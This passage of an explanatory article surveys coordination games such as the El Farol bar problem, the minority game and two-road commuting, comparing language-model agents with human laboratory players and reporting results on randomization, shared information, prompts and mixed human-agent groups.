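Randomness is the obvious remedy because it lets identical agents act differently. In Chong and colleagues' theory, stronger agents beyond the threshold can recover their advantage if each sometimes replaces its choice with a coin flip. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, they must flip a coin in just over two thirds of rounds when they make up half the population, and in more than 96% when they make up nine tenths. In the nine-tenths case, a stronger agent's payoff is only about 0.02 a round. The right rate of coin flips depends on how many other agents use the same model, which an agent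 has no direct way to know.

In the pilot, Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round and told it to use the number as it liked. The correlation between stronger agents fell in two of three settings, but their advantage did not return. Few agents seem to have used the number to randomize their choices. The simplest rule would be to choose side A when the number was below one half, but the stronger agents' choices matched this rule only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

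Mori and Johnson found that randomly flipping some of the agents' final choices kept behavior more varied than raising the model's temperature, which makes its wording less predictable. They suggest letting the language model set the probability of going and having an ordinary program make the random draw. None of the experiments tests this.

### Seeing more of the others' choices

Showing agents more of the record could lead to worse results if they all respond to it in the same way. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this in six games, including the bar problem. Ten agents, all running the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, played 20 rounds. The reward was 10 for an uncrowded evening at the bar, 1 for staying home and −2 for a crowded evening. The bar was crowded when seven or more agents went.

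Every agent saw its own history and the previous round's attendance. The experimenters also added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With 90 links, every agent could see every other agent's choices. The experimenters measured the group's total payoff over the game, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The table compares their results, averaged over 12 runs per setting, with some simple patterns of play under the same payoffs.

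| How the group played | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Exactly six go every round | 821 |
| Each goes with probability 0.6 | 375 |
| Language models, 25 links | 196 |
| Language models, no links | 192 |
| Language models, 70 links | 154 |
| Everyone stays home every round | 128 |
| Language models, all 90 links | 125 |

The agents' total earnings generally fell as they got more information, although a few links did no harm. With all 90 links, they earned slightly less than they would have without the bar. Selfish players who all randomize also do no better than if they had stayed home. The coin-flip baseline would have earned almost twice as much as the language models did in their best setting.

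The agents tended to move away from what their observed peers had just done, which makes sense for one agent but is self-defeating when all ten do it. Ilami and Heydari conclude that observation couples the agents' choices. In games where agents gain by agreeing or by sharing discoveries, the same coupling raised the total or left it unchanged.

The total also depended on who saw whom. With 40 links, it was 163 when a few well-connected agents formed a hub and 110 when the agents formed two tight clusters with a single bridge between them. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into its own poor pattern. They also found that delaying the extra information until late in the game lowered the total.

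The evidence comes from one small model, and Ilami and Heydari chose the bar's settings after trial runs. Under more ordinary settings the agents all tended to stay home, so the prompt describes going as "usually the better choice". This wording partly caused the swings in attendance, and another model might respond differently to the extra information.

### What plays the part of the reward

In the seven-night simulations, the reward was a number that changed an agent's estimates, and the researchers could predict the direction of learning from the reward formula. A language model agent instead receives its payoff as a sentence in the prompt, and how it interprets that sentence depends on the rest of the prompt and on its training.

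Payoffs only partly determine how these agents behave. Mori and Johnson's cautious and optimistic agents had the same payoffs, yet one group overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and the other in 89%. Takata and colleagues' agents had no stated payoff and still showed a desire to go out. Johnson's models were never shown the payoffs, which a separate program used to adjust the agents' dispositions.

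A prompt can also change how far ahead an agent looks. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent's share was proportional to its bid, and its payoff was the value of the share minus the bid. When the agents were told to maximize only the current round's payoff, they converged to the Nash equilibrium. For example, if two agents each value the whole resource at 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and gets a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and each has a payoff of 0.9.

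Yao and colleagues then told the agents to maximize their own total over ten rounds, explained that everyone would benefit if they all bid less, and advised them to punish anyone who took advantage. The agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint outcome. Their goal was still selfish, but it now covered a longer period, and they had advice on how to reach it. In larger groups this worked only if agents could see one another's bids. The game is also easier than the bar problem in one respect, because the agents cooperate by all doing the same thing.

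A more direct way to change agents' goals is to tell them whose interest to serve. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for selfish and collective strategies, using several synonyms for each term. Each model turned its strategies into short programs, which then played in groups of up to 256. With this method, people can read a strategy before using it, and the model doesn't have to be called in every round.

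Willis and colleagues studied a Collective Risk game rather than the El Farol bar problem, but the two have the same central difficulty. Each player either contributes or keeps 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. The group earns the most when exactly half contribute. With 64 players, that is 160 points a round, compared with 128 if everyone contributes and 64 if nobody does.

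The instructions had the intended effect on individual programs. Averaged over all the histories they might face, the collective programs contributed between 70% and 91% of the time, depending on the model, and the selfish ones between 19% and 24%. Groups did best, however, when about half their programs were collective. Groups with mostly collective programs contributed too much, because each program tended to contribute even when the group no longer needed it.

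At the bar, the same problem would be worse. If 100 agents all want the best for the group and each reasons that the others need the places more, nobody goes and the group gets nothing. Like the team reward, an instruction to serve the group gives every agent the right goal but doesn't tell any of them how to act on it. A difference reward would at least show each agent whether its own visit had helped. None of these studies gave one to language models at the bar, and it might not be enough. If 61 identical agents read that their visit did harm, all 61 may stay home the next week. The same symmetry stalled 't Hoen and Bohte's learners.

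In practice, each user may write the instruction for their own agent, leaving the system's designer no say in it. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who compared their results with others' and tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude had earned more. The table shows where the population ended up in their three games. The other two are a Public Goods game, in which contributions benefit everyone, and a Common Pool game, in which players harvest a resource that regrows. Welfare is scaled from 0%, the lowest total possible in the game, to 100%, the highest.

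| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common Pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. The 23% in the Collective Risk game is about what a group would get if nobody ever contributed. Small groups did better because a group of four sometimes consists, by chance, entirely of collective agents and earns enough for others to copy it. This almost never happens in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues present the result as a warning about the direction of such pressures, not a forecast, since real users may also care about things other than payoff. The strategies also came from small models on low reasoning settings.

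## Experiments with people, alone and alongside AI agents

Human players bring their own habits to the bar game instead of following a learning rule or prompt written for them. Economists began testing paid volunteers in games of this kind in the late 1980s. The number of people who took part was, on average, close to the equilibrium prediction, even though the players had no way to agree on it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "magic".

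### The bar game in the laboratory

Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018), in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*, ran a close copy of Arthur's game with 240 students in Spain, split into 24 groups of ten with a capacity of six. The instructions presented the game as a choice between A and B and didn't mention a bar. Each group played 150 rounds, and after each round the players learned how many had stayed out and their own earnings. Staying out paid a fixed amount. In eight of the groups, going paid a larger amount if at most six people went and nothing if more did.

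With low payoffs for going, an average of 6.24 people went, compared with 6.07 in the equilibrium where everyone randomizes. With high payoffs, 6.52 went, compared with 6.73. Raising the payoffs increased attendance, but by less than half as much as predicted. The other 16 groups played versions in which a nearly empty bar was unpleasant too, and their averages were also within half a person of equilibrium. Across all 24 groups, average attendance did not differ significantly from the prediction in 16, was significantly lower in seven, and was significantly higher in one.

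An average this close to equilibrium is a poor result for the players, because at equilibrium they earn no more by going to the bar than by staying home. The low-payoff players went slightly too often, which left them a little worse off than if they had never gone, assuming they chose independently. The high-payoff groups benefited from going less often than at equilibrium, because each skipped visit makes a crowded round less likely for the other players.

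The players also differed from one another. Kirman and colleagues tested a model in which all ten members of a group respond to payoffs with the same degree of randomness, and rejected it for 17 of the 24 groups.

Leady's University of Michigan doctoral thesis, *Essays on Bounded Rationality and Strategic Behavior in Experimental and Computational Economics*, reports bar game experiments with people and simulated agents. Before each round, players could see some of the others' earlier strategies and payoffs. Play did not converge to an equilibrium in which the same players always went to the bar and the rest always stayed home. People routinely copied the strategies that had earned the most, which made the outcome inefficient, much as crowding into the strategy with the best record did in the simulated minority game.

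### Who goes and who stays out

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the market entry game, a relative of the bar game. Each player either enters a market or stays out, and in the usual version the payoff for entering falls steadily with each entrant instead of dropping at one point. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, 1995), 20 players learned the market's capacity and then decided whether to enter. The number of entrants soon matched the Nash equilibrium, but individuals followed very different rules. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998), such differences did not diminish with practice.

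How closely play matches equilibrium depends on the payoffs. In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, Zwick and Rapoport (2002) studied a market that could support only a fixed number of firms, which is closer to Arthur's threshold. Even average entry did not converge to equilibrium, and the capacity and entry fee had significant effects. Some players always made the same choice and others randomized, but the largest group adjusted their choices from round to round in a way inconsistent with any model of random choice.

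These experiments left open whether people would eventually sort into regular goers and regular stayers, as the theorems about reinforcement learners predict, because many lasted too few rounds or kept changing the capacity. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, therefore had groups of six students play the same game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a lone entrant, and each additional entrant lowered the payoff for everyone who entered by $2. In the equilibrium without randomizing, two people always enter, earning $8.20 each, and four never do. In the equilibrium where everyone randomizes, each person enters 22% of the time, for an average of 1.32 entrants.

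Three groups played under each of three information rules. The table averages their results over all 100 rounds.

| What players learned after each round | Average number of entrants | Standard deviation | Average payoff | Complete sorting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff only | 1.89 | 0.95 | $7.82 | None of three groups |
| The number of entrants and the payoffs | 2.23 | 0.94 | $7.60 | None of three groups |
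| Every player's choice and payoff | 2.20 | 0.72 | $7.75 | Two of three groups |

People who saw only their own payoffs moved towards sorting into regular entrants and stayers near the end of the session. Those who also saw the number of entrants did no better, and too many of them kept entering. When players could see everyone's choices, one group settled into exactly two entrants and four stayers from round 54, and another did so from round 85. The third group kept to this split for only seven rounds.

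Standard learning models predict no benefit from knowing who entered, because a player's payoff depends only on how many did. One group's record suggests why it helped. Three players competed for the two profitable places, and for ten rounds they averaged only $6.20 each. One of them eventually gave up, and the split between entrants and non-entrants then lasted to the end. A player who sees the same two rivals enter every round has good reason to give up, but can't spot that pattern from the number of entrants alone. Only one group had such a contest, so this may not be how players usually sort themselves.

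Sorting did not recover much of the market's value. Two entrants gain $0.20 each over staying out, or $0.40 in all, while a single entrant would gain $2.20. The group would have earned most by taking turns as the only entrant, but no group did. In all nine sessions, players earned less on average over the 100 rounds than the $8 each could have had by staying out. Similarly, in the crowded seven-night game, even a stable arrangement of selfish players wastes most of the total.

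In the seven-night game, players also choose which night to attend. *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games* (2000) examines a similar choice in the laboratory, where people could enter either of two markets or neither. With experience, most players settled on a fixed rule for when to enter, based on the markets' combined capacity, but still chose between the markets at random.

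### Two roads

In other experiments, people choose between two roads instead of between going to the bar and staying home. In *Successful strategies in repeated minority games* (Chmura and Pitz, 2006), groups of nine people played the minority game for 100 rounds, choosing between roads A and B. Players in six groups learned only whether they had won, while those in another six also learned how many people had taken each road.

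| | Average number on road A | Standard deviation | Points per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told only whether they won | 4.50 | 1.38 | 37.4 |
| Also told the numbers on each road | 4.44 | 1.01 | 40.8 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 4.50 | 1.50 | 36.3 |
| Four and five in every round | 4 or 5 | 0.50 | 44.4 |

Players who knew only whether they had won did little better than coin-tossers, while those who knew the numbers recovered about half of the loss. The average on road A again does not show this difference. A split of four and five is a weak equilibrium without randomizing, although Chmura and Pitz write that the game has none. A player who switches from the road with five makes the other road the crowded one, and so still loses. The players came closer to this split than they would have by chance, but did not stay at it.

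People who often changed roads tended to earn less than those who stayed put. The correlation was negative in 11 of the 12 groups, and stronger where players knew the numbers. This doesn't prove that switching lowers earnings, since people who keep losing also have more reason to switch.

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road of lower capacity. With 18 players, the trip lasts 6 + 2n if n people take the main road and 12 + 3n if n people take the side road. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and six take the side road, so both trips last 30. The average numbers were close to equilibrium, but fluctuations persisted until the end of the sessions. Chmura and Pitz reported the same game with up to 90 players in *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour*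 (2007). The last column of the table gives the standard deviation that would result if each person independently took the side road one time in three.

| Players | Side road in equilibrium | Side road, observed average | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 5.98 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 36 | 12 | 12.21 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 54 | 18 | 17.98 | 3.24 | 3.46 |
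| 72 | 24 | 24.2 | 4.54 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 30.02 | 5.02 | 4.47 |

At every group size, the observed swings are close to what independent choices would produce. This comparison is more reliable for 18 players, with six groups, than for the larger sizes, with one group each.

Chmura and Pitz attribute part of this pattern to two opposite responses to a slow trip. Some people switch roads, while others stay because they expect everyone else to switch. In the experiments with 18 people, roughly 40% of players were the switching type and 20% the staying type. Because both types were present, a jam didn't send everyone to the other road at once.

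### One sentence added to a traffic report

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Tokyo published a two-road experiment that allowed them to compare people with language model agents in the same game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used two identical roads. If a road carries a share s of the commuters, the trip takes

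20 + 80s minutes

so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and a road that carries everyone takes 100. If a share p takes one road, the average over all commuters works out as 60 + 160(p − ½)². It rises with any imbalance, whichever road is the busier.

In the main experiment, 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini without its reasoning mode commuted for 60 rounds. Their roads in the first round were random. After that, each agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times for the past five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. It also received the day's traffic message, which was the only thing that differed between conditions. Ezaki and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

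| Daily message | Agents who took the road that had been emptier | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| The name of the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road | 4% | 95 minutes |

Choosing roads by independent coin tosses would give 60.8 minutes. With no message, nearly every agent changed roads each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth between them. The tip without a warning did best because it happened to divide the agents almost evenly. When the message also warned that the recommended road might become congested, nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded one, so the next day's message repeated the same recommendation and warning. About 96% of the agents ended up on one road, and this pattern persisted in all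 ten runs when the researchers extended them to round 100.

### Why the crowded road is not an equilibrium

Suppose 47 agents are on one road and three on the other. The trip takes 95.2 minutes on the crowded road. An agent who moves alone becomes the fourth driver on the other road, where the trip takes 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving almost 69 minutes. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can save time by switching alone. With 25 agents on each road, for example, everyone takes 60 minutes and a driver who switched would take 61.6.

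On the two roads, the even split is best for the group and is also where selfish drivers should end up. The agents did badly because they passed up an obvious selfish gain, unlike selfish agents in the seven-night game, who ruin the total by pursuing their own rewards. A better-designed reward would therefore not address the cause of the failure.

The agents did not learn from experience either. In groups of 20 with the warning, an agent that had just had a slow trip changed roads only 3% of the time, while the rare agent that had just had a fast trip always went back to the crowded road. Nearly every agent showed the staying response that Chmura and Pitz found in a minority of people. In one run, 89% of the reasons the agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though these explanations may not reflect how the model arrived at its choice. Adding yesterday's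 travel times to the warning made the gain visible, but the average travel time still fell only to 86 minutes.

The pattern broke when Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times at round 31. The next morning, at least 96% of the agents took the road that had been emptier and jammed it. The average travel time then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50.

Warning a quarter or half of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the rest saw travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with 20. About 70% of agents who saw travel times took the emptier road, compared with 4% of warned agents, so warning about 30% of the group sends roughly half of it each way. Using two messages added variety to the choices of the agents, which were all copies of one model.

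### Claude, Gemini and models that reason

Ezaki and colleagues tested the tip with and without the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, five times each. The warning shifted both models' behavior in the same direction as GPT's, but neither settled on one road, and average travel time rose by only about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini.

These models already tended to avoid the recommended road with the tip alone. Only 26% of Claude agents and 24% of Gemini agents took it, and the warning lowered both figures to 13%. A group's excess travel time has two parts, one from the average imbalance between the roads and one from changes in that imbalance between rounds. For Claude, the warning's larger average imbalance added 12.5 minutes, but steadier choices cut 9.8. For Gemini, the figures were 10.7 and 5.4. The net effect was therefore small because the groups were already somewhat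 unbalanced without the warning, not because they coordinated better.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini. Groups with the warning averaged 70.0 minutes at low reasoning effort and 74.7 at medium, compared with 91.5 without reasoning in the matching runs. With reasoning, none of these groups locked onto one road. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road in all ten runs, with or without the warning, and averaged about 90 minutes. So a newer model that reasons before choosing can do worse, as some larger models did in the bar games played only by language models.

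### The same warning given to people

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online and put them in 12 groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Each person received £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 that grew as their own average travel time fell.

All 12 human groups stayed near balance. They averaged 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the warning, close to the 62.0 expected if 20 people chose by tossing coins. The warning had no detectable effect on the human totals, although 12 groups are too few to rule out a small one. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the warning.

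About four in five people said that the report had influenced them moderately or strongly, but they used it in opposite ways. Under the warning, 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. People who often followed the tip in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Of 100 GPT agents given the warning, 98 followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people.

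Ezaki and colleagues caution that their design does not prove these varied habits produced the balance. The human and agent sessions also took place at different times, and only the people had money at stake. Still, the human result agrees with the Bonn experiments, where groups with both kinds of response fluctuated about as much as independent choosers would.

### People and agents on the same roads

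Another 240 people shared their roads with GPT agents, in 24 groups of 20 players. Every group received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many or which. The agents were not told that people were playing. The table gives averages over eight groups for each mix of people and agents, and the last column shows how often people took the road that had been emptier.

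| Agents | People | Group's travel time | Agents' travel time | People's travel time | People on the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 61.9 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 83% |
| 15 | 5 | 71.0 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 91% |

With five agents, people compensated for the agents' choices, and both groups had about the same travel time. With ten, the people could still balance the roads, but only if almost all of them took the one that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, they could not. If all 15 take one road and the five people take the other, the agents need 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people need 40. An agent that switched roads would need only 44 minutes, so this is not an equilibrium, and neither was the run with 50 agents.

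People adapted during the session. In the groups with 15 agents, the share of people taking the emptier road rose from 62% in the opening rounds to 95% in the last ten. Across the mixed groups, people changed roads after 73% of slow trips and 22% of fast ones. They adapted without knowing how many of the players were AI. When asked at the end, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average in groups where the true figures were 25%, 50% and 75%.

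The group average hides how unevenly the delay was shared. A group with 15 agents averaged 71 minutes, compared with 96 for an all-agent group, but the improvement came from five people who had a fast road nearly to themselves. Of the 240 people in the mixed groups, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, and none of the 240 agents did. If an agent drives or books on someone's behalf, that person would bear the delay. The experiment was a game that assigned delays to its players, so it doesn't show how a commercial service would perform, and its roads were simpler than most. All the agents ran one model with one prompt, and the instruction to think about other drivers' reactions may have encouraged them to avoid the fast road.

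### An empty city during the Olympics

A forecast can also keep people away from a real place. During the 2012 London Olympics, commentators called the city a ghost town, although officials had predicted it would be packed. City AM's *The Santa Fe bar with a useful lesson for London's Olympic organisers* explains this with Arthur's game, in which a forecast turns out wrong if everyone believes it.

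The comparison is an analogy from a newspaper column that gives no visitor counts or evidence of why people stayed away. The Games were a single event, so Londoners could not learn from earlier weeks as the bar's regulars do. The prediction changed what people expected to find in the city but not their incentives, whereas a congestion charge changes what the journey costs them. A charge is therefore closer to the new rewards in the seven-night game, and it resembles the entry fee that affected play in Zwick and Rapoport's laboratory market.
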